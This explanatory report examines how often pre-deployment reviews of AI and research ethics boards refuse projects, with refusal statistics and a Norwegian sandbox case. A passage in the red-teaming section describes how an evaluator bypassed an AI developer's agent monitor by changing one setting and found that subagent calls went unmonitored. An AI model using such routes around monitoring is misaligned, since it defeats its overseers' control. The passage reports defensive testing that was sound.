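# Why cooperative pre-deployment reviews of AI rarely end in a verdict to stop

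## What is a cooperative review, and what would count as a verdict to stop?

In a cooperative review, people outside the team that built an AI system examine it before its release, relying on the developer's consent, information and continued participation. Regulators, government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial testers conduct these reviews. They examine frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and much simpler products, such as software that processes personal data for a single company. Usually the reviewer gives advice, the developer fixes some faults, and the system is released, sometimes with conditions. Reviewers rarely say that it should not be released at all.

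The word "refusal" can mean either a verdict to stop or a veto. A verdict to stop is a reviewer's stated conclusion that a system should not go ahead in the form submitted, whether or not that conclusion is binding. A veto is the legal or contractual power to prevent the release. An adviser without a veto can still deliver a verdict to stop, though the developer may release the system anyway. It is also possible for a board to hold a veto for years and never refuse anything. The refusal rate, an obvious measure of how strict a review is, is the number of verdicts to stop divided by the number of completed reviews of the same kind.

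### Four kinds of review

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator advises on and supervises the testing of selected new products for a limited time. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority created one for AI in 2020 and takes about four projects a year, according to *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025). The regulator gives participating companies free guidance, and in exchange they agree to be fully open about the assessments. Company and regulator work through the legal questions together, and an exit report records what they tested and learned. The conclusions are not binding decisions or prior approval. Participants can decide whether to follow the regulator's advice, but they must still obey data protection law.

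Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers find the faults before release. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at the AI developer Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the flaws this exposed. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting was enough to route an agent's activity around it. Another bug left calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. The system was already in use internally rather than awaiting launch, but the sequence of attack, report and patch is typical. *Frontier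 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in penetration testing, an older practice in which companies hire experts to break into their computers. The testers provide a list of weaknesses ranked by severity, with recommended fixes, and often go through several rounds.

In a third-party model evaluation, an organisation outside the developer tests what a model can do, or checks the developer's claims about its safety. It might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute's earlier account of its methods, *Early lessons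 from evaluating frontier AI systems*, gives one to two weeks for even the lightest tier of automated testing, including quality checks and reporting, and says the deepest tier can take several weeks.

An ethics board reviews research before it begins. The kind with the clearest powers is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Suppose a hospital team wants to try experimental diagnostic software on its patients, in a study that falls under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration. The team sends its plans to the board, whose members judge them by the criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*. Risks to the subjects must be as small as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, the selection of subjects must be equitable, and the subjects must normally give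 informed consent. The criteria also fence the board in. It should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, for instance on public policy, which is exactly where many worries about AI lie. (A technology company may set up an ethics board of its own as well, but such a board has whatever powers the company chooses to give it.)

| | Regulatory sandbox | Red-team exercise | Third-party model evaluation | Ethics board (IRB) |
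|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company applies and the regulator selects | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, sometimes under a standing agreement with a government institute | The researcher, because the law requires it |
| Who sets the scope | Both, in an agreed plan | Both, within the access the developer grants | Both, within the access the developer grants | Regulations set the criteria |
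| Who pays | The regulator, though the company bears its own costs | The developer, or the testers' own funders | Governments, philanthropy and developers | The research institution, or the study's sponsor through fees |
| Who decides on release | The company | The developer | The developer | The board must approve, and the institution may still say no |
| Default on silence | The company may launch | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The study does not start |

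The table is a simplification, partly because law is starting to apply to the first row. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These rules oblige a developer to undergo an examination, but not to wait for the examiner's permission.

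### Advice and veto

An IRB also works through dialogue, so from the inside its work can look much like that of the other reviewers. The board corresponds with the researcher, asks for changes and reads the revised version. If it disapproves a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, in person or on paper.

The difference comes from a provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, under which hospital or university officials may reject a study that the board has approved but may not approve one that the board has not. So if the board says nothing by the deadline, the study does not start. A board member with a doubt can hold out for an answer, and the researcher has good reason to give one. An outside evaluator with the same doubt about a frontier model has to persuade the developer before the launch date, because the developer can launch without the evaluator's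 approval. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes how developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they think will be most informative, then judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Even on an IRB, not every reviewer can reject a study. For certain research that carries no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to studies already under way, the chair or an experienced member may conduct an expedited review without a meeting. This reviewer can approve the research or require changes, but only the board can disapprove it, at a convened meeting. A refusal rate computed over all of a board's reviews therefore includes many in which the reviewer had no power to refuse.

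Authorities running a sandbox can sometimes do more than advise. Under the EU AI Act's provisions on *AI regulatory sandboxes*, national authorities can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing, or a company's participation, if a significant risk cannot be effectively mitigated. A suspension stops the test but does not determine whether the product can later reach the market. That depends on the authorities' ordinary corrective powers, which the sandbox does not change.

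### The range of outcomes

A review can end in several ways that fall between a clear no and a clear yes, and some of them are hard to tell apart.

Deferral is the outcome closest to refusal. The reviewer puts off the decision and asks for more information or a new version. This counts as a verdict to stop if the reviewer states that the system should not go ahead as it stands, but it is only a delay if the reviewer just lacks a document. The next closest is withdrawal, where one side leaves before the review reaches a conclusion. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, runs a free sandbox that companies apply to join, as *The Guide to the Sandbox* explains. Either side may pull out. The ICO's *Early exit strategy* gives some possible reasons, such as failure to agree on a feasible plan, concerns about how the plans are progressing, or the company's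 inability to meet certain requirements. When a regulator withdraws because a company cannot meet a requirement, that looks much like a refusal, but the register will show it as a departure.

Restricted release means release to selected users, or with some abilities blocked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access (where the model stays on the developer's own servers) as options for developers. This outcome is hard to classify because a reviewer who objected to a general release may have mostly persuaded the developer. A reviewer's conclusion that the general release should not happen counts as a verdict to stop, whether or not the developer then goes ahead with a restricted one.

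Conditional approval is permission, or a favourable opinion, that depends on stated changes. It is sensible to distinguish it from a verdict to stop by whether the reviewer has said yes. "Approved once you correct page four" is a conditional approval, while "We cannot approve this, send us a new plan" is a verdict to stop, even if the reviewer readily approves the new plan a month later. Every condition implies that something in the submitted version was wrong, so a definition that counted any required change as a verdict to stop would include every corrected consent form.

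Outright approval is uncommon outside ethics boards. The closest equivalent in the British sandbox is a statement of regulatory comfort, which a company can ask to receive when it leaves. According to the ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan?*, the statement will, where possible, state that the regulator saw no indication, based on the information it received, that the product would break data protection law. It covers only the product as it was in the sandbox, and the ICO can revoke it.

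Reviewers of frontier models very often report findings without giving a verdict. The AI Security Institute considers the science "too nascent" for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe, and prefers to be a "constructive partner" to developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what the models can do among the purposes, but not a decision for or against release. A report of this sort may contain alarming results and still not count as a refusal, because nobody asked the evaluator for a yes or a no. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on 16 experts from developers,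 evaluation companies, universities and civil society, who said that evaluations might not always lead to meaningful changes in release decisions. The institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe models.

### Two problems with counting

Outsiders can't calculate how often reviews end in a verdict to stop, because the reviews are confidential and the total number isn't public. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased at the time, but did not say how many took place before release. NIST does not say why those models were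 unreleased. Their developers may have held them back because of what the testers found, or may just as well have been waiting for a launch date.

The reviews that become public may also be unrepresentative. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that developers who can choose when to commission a review may do so when they expect good news. They also discuss exit clauses that would let a developer block publication of the findings, leaving the public to learn only the purpose and dates of the engagement. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a wider report on frontier risks and let it publish without their approval. Because terms vary this much, nobody can tell from the published cases how many reviews have ended in a verdict to stop, or even whether the share among published reviews is higher or lower than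 the share among all reviews.

The second problem, which would remain even if every contract were public, is that a system repaired during the review is never recorded as a refusal. Suppose an evaluator shows that a certain trick gets a model to answer a dangerous question. The developer strengthens the safeguard (any measure that limits what the model will do or who may use it), and the evaluator tries the trick again and fails. The final report describes a model that resists the trick, although a conclusion written on the first day might have been a verdict to stop. The same reviewer applying the same standard can therefore have very different refusal rates, depending on whether one counts at the first submission or at the end.

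A low refusal rate has at least three possible explanations. Few systems may deserve refusal, because developers mostly submit work that is already in decent shape. Reviewers may object often, but developers fix the problems before anyone writes a conclusion. Or reviewers may be unable to refuse, because they lack the authority or access, or because the procedure has no step for refusing. The rate alone does not distinguish these explanations, but the record behind it sometimes can. If developers fix the problems, early drafts of the review should contain many serious complaints, and the released system should be free of the faults they describe. If reviewers cannot refuse, those faults should still be there at release. If few systems deserve refusal, the drafts should contain few serious complaints and the system should cause little trouble after release, though drafts could also be sparse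 because the reviewer had four days and saw very little.

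## How often do research ethics boards refuse a study?

Research ethics boards have veto power, which most reviewers of AI lack, but the boards rarely use it. Researchers and health agencies have counted the boards' decisions since 1969. In most published counts, the boards refuse between zero and 7 percent of the studies they consider and ask for changes to roughly half or more.

### Early counts in the United States

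In the first known survey, conducted in 1969 and published in 1973, Barber and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 300 American boards for biomedical research. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, which summarises this and later studies, reports that 34 percent of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. This figure counts boards rather than projects, and it depends on what one person at each institution knew. Some boards may also have had little time to object to anything, since about 30 percent were set up after the US Public Health Service introduced its review requirements in 1966.

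By the mid-1970s boards were much more active. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) drew a probability sample of 61 institutions and interviewed more than 2,000 researchers whose proposals had gone to a board between July 1974 and June 1975. The boards had modified or asked for more information about half of the projects, and had approved 44 percent as submitted. Data were missing for the other 6 percent, so outright refusals could make up at most 6 percent of the total. Boards differed widely. Fourteen percent modified every study, while 22 percent modified no more than a third. The quality of proposals probably did not vary that much between institutions, so boards' own habits must explain part of the difference.

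Chlebowski (1984) followed one board at a major teaching hospital for twelve months. The board received 168 new protocols (written study plans), approved 27.9 percent without comment and 64.4 percent with comments, deferred 13, and rejected none. Members deferred a protocol when the design seemed unlikely to answer the research question, when lay members doubted that participants had enough protection, or when the consent form had major problems. Researchers resubmitted nine of the 13 and got approval, and they dropped the other four.

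This board's refusal rate was 7.7 percent at first submission if every deferral counts as a verdict to stop, and zero if only a final disapproval counts. But four studies the board had objected to never went ahead, and a table of final decisions would not show them.

Refusals were just as rare in political science, where Cleary (1987) surveyed the chairs of departments with doctoral programmes. Boards had approved 159 of the departments' protocols without changes and 22 after changes, and had denied none. Fewer than half of the chairs replied, and a chair may not hear about every student whose application fails.

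In the largest American study, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) sent questionnaires to the chairs of 491 boards, asking, among other things, how many protocols their boards approved as submitted and how many they changed. The National Academies considered the findings hard to evaluate because the federal office that sponsored the study never paid to complete the second volume, which was to contain the questionnaires and technical details.

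### The path of a protocol

The review procedure explains much of this pattern. A study's level of risk determines who reviews it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes three levels of review. Studies such as anonymous surveys can be exempt and need only an administrative check. Expedited review covers low-risk work such as taking small blood samples. Clinical trials that test a treatment always go to the full board.

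At the meeting, the board has several options short of refusal. Marshall University's *Protocol Flow Chart* lists approval, modifications the chair can check, modifications that must return to the full board, and deferral, as well as a path to disapproval. If the board wants modifications, the researcher revises and resubmits the documents. Brown University reserves "contingent" approval for minor changes so specific that the researcher need only agree to them. If the board can't fully evaluate the study without substantial changes or more information, it defers the study.

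Under the University of Pennsylvania's *IRB Determination Guidance* (2023), a board disapproves a study only when the study fails the regulatory criteria and the board cannot offer modifications that might allow approval. A member who wants a refusal therefore has to show that the study has a serious fault and that nobody on the board can think of a remedy.

Suppose the hospital team from the previous section asks a board to let it try experimental diagnostic software on patients. One member fears that doctors will follow the software when it is wrong, and wants to disapprove the study. Another suggests that each doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. If that would reduce the risk enough, the study no longer fits Pennsylvania's definition of disapproval, and the record will show a required modification, even though the objection was just as serious. The studies that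 boards refuse outright are therefore mostly those whose central purpose is unacceptable or whose researchers won't make the required change.

Refusal is also less likely because the study has not begun. With no patients enrolled, a revision usually takes some rewriting and a few weeks.

### England's annual figures

England's counterparts to IRBs are called research ethics committees. According to the Health Research Authority's *Annual Report Summary for RECs in England*, full committee meetings reviewed 2,761 applications in the year to March 2019. Committees gave 4.3 percent an unfavourable opinion, which means that significant ethical issues remained unresolved. They gave 75.2 percent a provisional opinion, which means that the researcher had to address ethical issues or supply more information before the committee could decide. Another 15.4 percent received a favourable opinion with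 additional conditions, and 5.1 percent received one with only the standard conditions.

The published totals don't separate provisional opinions that in effect refuse a study from those that only ask for a missing document, so the refusal rate at first review could be anywhere from 4.3 to 79.5 percent.

Committees gave an unfavourable opinion to 1.8 percent of drug trials, the riskiest studies, compared with 8.9 percent of studies using questionnaires, interviews or mixed methods. A likely reason is that drug trial applications are better prepared. Drug companies employ people who write them for a living, while a student may be submitting a questionnaire study for the first time.

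Ethics committees can no longer refuse a drug trial at their first review. The Health Research Authority's *Annual report RECs England 1 April 2021 31 March 2022* explains that since January 2022, applicants have received a single decision combining the committee's opinion with that of the medicines regulator. Under this system, the committee can issue only a provisional opinion at first review, so a count of refusals at that stage would be zero regardless of the quality of the applications.

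The Health Research Authority's *Annual report Research Ethics Committees England 1 April 2023 31 March 2024* covers 608 drug trials that received a provisional opinion, which is a request for changes before the final decision. Of these, 574 later received a favourable opinion and 27, or about 4 percent, an unfavourable one. Committees therefore usually approve a trial after requesting changes, but they sometimes refuse it after reading the response. Among other types of study, 70 percent received a provisional opinion at first review, close to the 73 percent of the year before.

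In one trial, giving ethics committees an ethics officer to help speed up approval did little to change their first decisions. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* compares six English committees that had an officer's help in 2013 with 18 that did not. The six gave favourable opinions to 33 percent of applications both before and during the trial, while the share in the comparison group fell from 29 to 26 percent.

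Applicants who receive an unfavourable opinion can appeal and have a second committee review the same application, but few do. In 2018–19, committees refused roughly 120 full applications and the Authority received six appeals. Five ended in a favourable opinion, four of them after the second committee had asked for further information. All three appeals in 2021–22 failed. In 2023–24, four out of seven succeeded, one failed, and the Authority advised the other two applicants to submit new applications. People who appeal presumably have stronger cases than those who don't, but these results suggest that some refusals depended on which committee read the application.

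### Counts from other countries

Boards elsewhere show much the same pattern, though a few of the counts also include studies that dropped out before anyone recorded a refusal. The Israeli military, for example, screens proposals before its board sees them. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* covers 377 proposals from 2013 to 2015. The screeners excluded 13 for flaws they considered insurmountable, and the board rejected 19 of the 329 it discussed. The board thus refused 5.8 percent of the proposals it discussed, while 8.5 percent of all proposals failed at one of the two stages.

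*The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* examines 1,143 protocols declared to 25 committees in 1994. The committees rejected 16, and researchers withdrew three times as many, 48, before approval. Some of those researchers may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, and others because they had lost their funding. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, which covers a Thai committee, excludes from its figures 13 studies withdrawn either by the researcher or by the committee after the researcher had not answered for a long time.

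Refusal rates usually fall between those of two smaller committees, one in Spain and one in Kyrgyzstan. *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* reports that the committee of La Rioja, in Spain, rejected 7 percent of applications at first review. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the Kyrgyz committee rejected none in five years.

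| Boards and period | Applications | Refused | Changed or sent back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US teaching hospital, 12 months (published 1984) | 168 | 0 | 64.4% approved with comments, 7.7% deferred | National Academies |
| 25 French committees, 1994 | 1,143 | 16 (1.4%) | 69% of the 976 protocols studied in detail | *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* |
| Thai university faculty, 2010–13 | Clinical and non-clinical studies, counted separately | 2% of clinical, 1% of non-clinical | 13% of clinical and 1% of non-clinical deferred; most others approved with revisions | *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* |
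| Israeli military, 2013–15 | 329 | 19 (5.8%) | 44% of those approved | *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* |
| England, full meetings, 2018–19 | 2,761 | 4.3% | 75.2% provisional | Health Research Authority |
| Kyrgyz committee, 2018–22 | 138 | 0 | 42.8% provisional, 2.2% to reconsider | *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* |
| La Rioja, Spain, 2019–20 | 125 | 9 (7%) at first review | 48% needed at least two reviews | *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* |

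One board is far outside this range. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* reports that the board did not approve 56 of 215 proposals over five years, or 26 percent. These proposals had gone through more revisions than the successful ones, and 50 of the 56 were in expedited review. They seem more likely to have stalled in correspondence with the board than to have been turned away as dangerous, though some may well have been refusals.

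### Tests with faulty studies

Counting decisions can't show whether boards refuse the right studies, because that requires knowing in advance which studies are bad. Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three protocols to 32 boards at major American universities. Each had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The 22 boards that took part mostly objected to the consent forms, but they didn't agree on what was wrong with them, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs.

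The chair of one participating board replied that scientific design was not the board's responsibility. This matters for the refusal rate because a hopeless design is one of the few faults that rewriting the consent form can't fix. The disagreement continues. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* reports findings that many boards routinely overlook a legal requirement to assess scientific merit, so volunteers may join trials with no chance of producing a useful result.

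Other evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in 1996 and examined documents from 125 studies that US federal agencies had approved and funded. Its reviewers rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious), and gave 14 percent of the studies a 4 or a 5. All the studies rated 4 or 5 carried more than minimal risk. Some consent forms suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when a benefit was highly unlikely, which is the kind of fault that ethics review is supposed to catch. Two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, so the percentage may not hold for medical research in general.

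Agreement among boards does not prove much either. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols that went to a total of 34 boards, none of which objected. Both studies may have been ethically sound, but one went on hold for scientific reasons when 15 boards had made their decisions and the sixteenth had yet to answer.

In 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted a study protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards. Such boards charge fees for their reviews and have no ties to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that one of the three approved the study. After the investigation became public, that board, Coast IRB, agreed to review no new studies regulated by the Food and Drug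 Administration (FDA) and to admit no new subjects to existing ones, and it later closed.

A sample of three is too small to show how many boards would have approved the study. But the test does expose a weakness that refusal rates don't show. If a sponsor can choose among boards, two of them can withhold approval and the study may still go ahead with the third. GAO also registered a fictitious board with the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the review of research supported by the US health department. Officials said the department did not check whether registrations were factual. The office later added disclaimers to its web pages, warning that registration does not indicate a board's competence.

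In 2023, GAO found that the government still did not know how well boards protect people. The United States had about 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA had averaged 133 inspections a year since 2010. Inspectors checked whether boards followed the regulations, but neither agency had assessed how well the reviews protected participants, partly because no validated measure existed and partly because boards are only one of several protections. GAO recommended that the agencies find ways to measure effectiveness, and the health department agreed. Without such a measure, no one can show that a board that refuses 5 percent of studies protects people better than one that refuses none.

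### Revision as protection, and as obstruction

Defenders of the boards argue that a board succeeds when its revisions make a study safer, and that it needs to refuse a study only when revision fails to do so. The Israeli military's record gives this view some support. Its board required 190 revisions to 134 approved studies, and about a third concerned extra precautions for soldiers who volunteer, who may find it hard to say no to a superior. The Kyrgyz committee's recommendations dealt mostly with the handling of data, but more than a quarter concerned participants' protection and rights.

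People have had the same argument about committees that review animal experiments. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* discusses a study of Swedish committees between 1989 and 2000. The committees approved the great majority of applications, 18.1 percent of them only after changes. Most of the changes were "refinements", adjustments to procedures that reduce the animals' suffering. Some critics took the high approval rate as a sign that the committees did not work. Others answered that there is no standard for what proportion of applications a committee should reject.

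The defence holds only if the revisions help, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. Gray and colleagues compared consent forms before and after boards had changed them, and found no significant difference in average readability or completeness. Boards changed consent forms and procedures more often than anything else. At least 96 percent of the board members and researchers in the same study believed that the reviews had protected people to some extent. They may have been right, since a board can also lower a dose or exclude high-risk patients, but their confidence is no substitute for measuring harm.

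Researchers often make the opposite complaint, that boards obstruct work that would hurt nobody. The Institute for Progress describes a study of a rare disease that used only samples already in a biobank. Such research normally qualifies for exempt or expedited review, but approval took two and a half years. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and directed them to a specialist employee, who took six months to produce a first draft. The study appears in the statistics as an approval like any other. The institute also cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths.

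The institute blames fear of sanctions more than excessive concern for patients. Between 1998 and 2002, after several scandals, the US health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities. Inspectors concentrated on whether boards had documented each step properly, and universities hired compliance staff in response. If the institute is right, boards may be both lenient and obstructive because they spend their effort on paperwork, which slows down harmless studies without necessarily stopping bad ones.

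The institute proposes letting researchers choose among accredited boards, which would then compete on speed, clarity and rigour. It argues that an outside board is less exposed to pressure from a university's powerful professors. The Coast case illustrates an obvious objection, which is that researchers with weak protocols would have an incentive to choose permissive boards. Accreditation might limit that risk if accreditors tested boards by submitting faulty protocols, as GAO did, instead of only inspecting their files.

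British research ethics committees send most applications back at least once, but their own part of the review typically takes about a month. In 2025 they gave 3,990 final opinions, and the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026) reports a median time of 29 days for commercial research and 28 for the rest. These figures exclude the time researchers spend answering the committees' objections, so most researchers wait longer for a final opinion.

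## Do regulatory sandboxes ever turn a project away?

Regulatory sandboxes turn away most of the companies that apply, but there is little sign that they reject projects they have already let in. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened its sandbox for financial technology in 2016, had accepted 27 percent of applications by the end of 2023. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, accepted 21 percent in its first four rounds. Datatilsynet's sandbox only gives advice, so none of its projects can end in a binding refusal, but one ended in a report that came close to telling a government agency to stop.

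### One project from application to exit

The agency was NAV, which runs Norway's employment services and pays sickness benefits. By the 26th week of a sick leave, NAV must hold a meeting with the employee and the employer unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. It has to decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting, so it must guess whether the employee will have recovered by week 26. NAV suspected it was calling too many meetings and built a machine-learning model to predict how long each sick leave would last. An adviser would see the prediction, along with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three to a shorter one, and then decide whether to call the meeting.

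NAV's application was one of 25 for the four places in the first round of Datatilsynet's sandbox. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from outside consultants, describes the selection process. An internal committee interviews every applicant, an outside group helps judge the benefit to society, and Datatilsynet's leadership makes the final choice. A project must involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the sandbox, and fall under Datatilsynet's jurisdiction. Datatilsynet also prefers projects that raise questions whose answers will help other organisations.

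Most refusals happen at this stage, but they are weak evidence of whether a product is safe or lawful. Datatilsynet told the evaluators that many early applicants mainly wanted to know whether they had a legal basis for using personal data, which was not the kind of question it hoped to explore. An applicant turned away for that reason misses out on some free advice but can carry on with the product.

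Once the Norwegian sandbox admits a project, the company and Datatilsynet agree on a plan, usually for three to six months with three to five workshops. Datatilsynet's staff help the company assess privacy risks and suggest legal or technical solutions, but the sandbox has no technical platform for testing. Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective action against a company while it is taking part. A project could still stop at this stage if either side withdrew, or if the advice was so discouraging that the company gave up.

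NAV had already done thorough legal work and arrived with a tool that was almost ready to use, so its project became more of a quality check than a joint development. The last stage is the exit report, which the team starts drafting during the project and Datatilsynet approves at the end. A negative conclusion would appear in that report.

### What the exit report found

Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) considers the model's use separately from its development. To use the model, NAV would process data about a person currently on sick leave, in order to make a decision the law already requires. To develop it, NAV needed data about a large number of people who had been on sick leave, including their diagnoses, absence history and free text from their sick notes. Most of these people were no longer on sick leave and would gain nothing from the prediction.

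Under European data protection law, a public body that processes such data needs a basis in national law, and the more intrusive the processing, the clearer that basis should be. NAV relied mainly on its duty to hold the meetings and its general power to collect information for its work. Datatilsynet thought these provisions could cover using the model to support advisers' decisions, but doubted that they covered developing it, because their wording, read naturally, did not extend to training an AI tool on former clients' records.

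Datatilsynet also concluded that NAV could use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it, so the doubt about development undermined the favourable finding about use. The summary at the front of the report leaves out this condition, stating only that NAV has a legal basis for using AI in these decisions and that the basis for development is uncertain. Datatilsynet's *NAV*, the summary on its English website, does the same. Someone who reads only a summary could easily mistake the result for approval with one open question.

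NAV also hoped eventually to automate the decision about whether to call a meeting, but European law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. An automated decision to call a meeting might be prohibited, because the person has to attend and could, in the worst case, lose their sickness benefit for staying away. An automated decision not to call one might be allowed, provided the person had a real opportunity to ask for a meeting. Even if an adviser made the decision, Datatilsynet saw a risk that busy staff would accept every prediction without thinking. It recommended training, and routines to detect this.

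The report was more positive about NAV's work on fairness. NAV had developed ways to compare the model's results for different groups, and it treated failing to hold a needed meeting as a worse error than holding an unnecessary one. But some tests for discrimination would require personal data that the model did not otherwise use, and using that data would need its own legal assessment. Datatilsynet also pointed out that the length of an absence is sometimes a poor indicator of whether a meeting is needed. A pregnant woman, for instance, may be on long sick leave and still obviously not need a meeting.

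Datatilsynet concluded that NAV would need a clear basis in new legislation to develop the model further. It didn't call the model unlawful or tell NAV to abandon it, and it left NAV responsible for judging whether the processing was lawful. But because that legislation didn't yet exist, the conclusion amounted to advice against going ahead for now. It would be reasonable to count this as a verdict to stop, unless a verdict requires an explicit refusal.

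The report came out in January 2022 and ends with the call for legislation, so it does not record whether NAV followed the advice. In a slide, Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, calls the outcome a "Catch-22" because NAV had a legal basis for using machine-learning models but not for training them. Digdir also presents the case as groundwork for new legislation. If NAV shelved the model, the sandbox would have helped to stop a project without issuing a refusal. If NAV continued, only Datatilsynet's ordinary powers could have stopped it.

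### How many projects get in, and how many come out

The FCA has by far the longest series of figures. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, covers the sandbox since it opened. The FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts until 2021 and has taken applications year-round since then.

| Sandbox and period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
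|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, seven cohorts, 2016–21 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| FCA, after the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| FCA, 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| FCA, April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| FCA, April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |
| Datatilsynet, four rounds, 2021–23 | 63 | 13 | 21% |

The FCA may not have become as strict after 2021 as the drop in its acceptance rate suggests. It adds accepted firms to its public list only once they begin testing, and some recent applications may still be waiting for a decision. The 10 percent rate for the latest year could therefore rise without any change in policy.

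In 2023/24 the FCA declined 71 percent of the applications it assessed for full support from its innovation programmes, which include the sandbox. More than two thirds of the rejected applications failed several eligibility criteria. Failing to qualify for a support programme is different from having a product examined and found dangerous.

Figures on what happens after entry are much scarcer. Financial Reporter's *90% of FCA's Sandbox firms heading towards launch* covers the FCA's own report on the sandbox's first year. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to testing. The FCA later put the number of acceptances for the same two cohorts at 55. About 90 percent of the firms that completed testing were heading for the market.

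That percentage leaves out nearly all the firms that might have been refused or told to stop. Nine accepted firms had not gone on to testing, and any firm that abandoned its test would be missing too. Even if 90 percent of the 41 firms that tested had reached the market, they would have made up only about a quarter of the applicants. The figure also doesn't show how many of the others stopped because the FCA objected, since a start-up can also run out of money or find that nobody wants its product.

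An international trial lost even more firms before live testing. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) describes an attempt by a network of financial regulators to let firms test products in several countries at once. Applicants had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Much of the loss was probably because each additional regulator could turn a firm away. The network has not run a second round.

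In Norway, ten projects had finished by April 2023 and two more had just begun. These 12 projects probably account for all 13 accepted applicants, because two of them, the software company Simplifai and the energy regulator NVE, appear to have shared one. If so, nobody had withdrawn. Simplifai and NVE examined software that files and archives public bodies' emails. As with NAV, the project exposed a gap in the law and led to a proposal to change the law. Datatilsynet's *Simplifai and NVE, exit report* recommends new archive legislation to regulate such uses of machine learning.

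One expert told Stenstadvold and colleagues about a project that stopped because of another ministry's rules, which Datatilsynet had no power over. The evaluators do not name the project. Products have to comply with other laws besides data protection, so a company can leave a sandbox with encouraging advice and still be unable to launch.

### Article 57 of the EU AI Act

The European Union is now building sandboxes with more legal force. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a joint one, though companies join voluntarily. Article 57 contains the main rules for how the sandboxes operate.

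To refuse a project during testing, authorities would use their power, also in Article 57, to suspend a test or end a company's participation over significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then inform the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation. The same paragraph requires them to use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation. An official who is unsure whether a risk is bad enough to justify suspension therefore has a legal reason to keep looking for a way to fix it.

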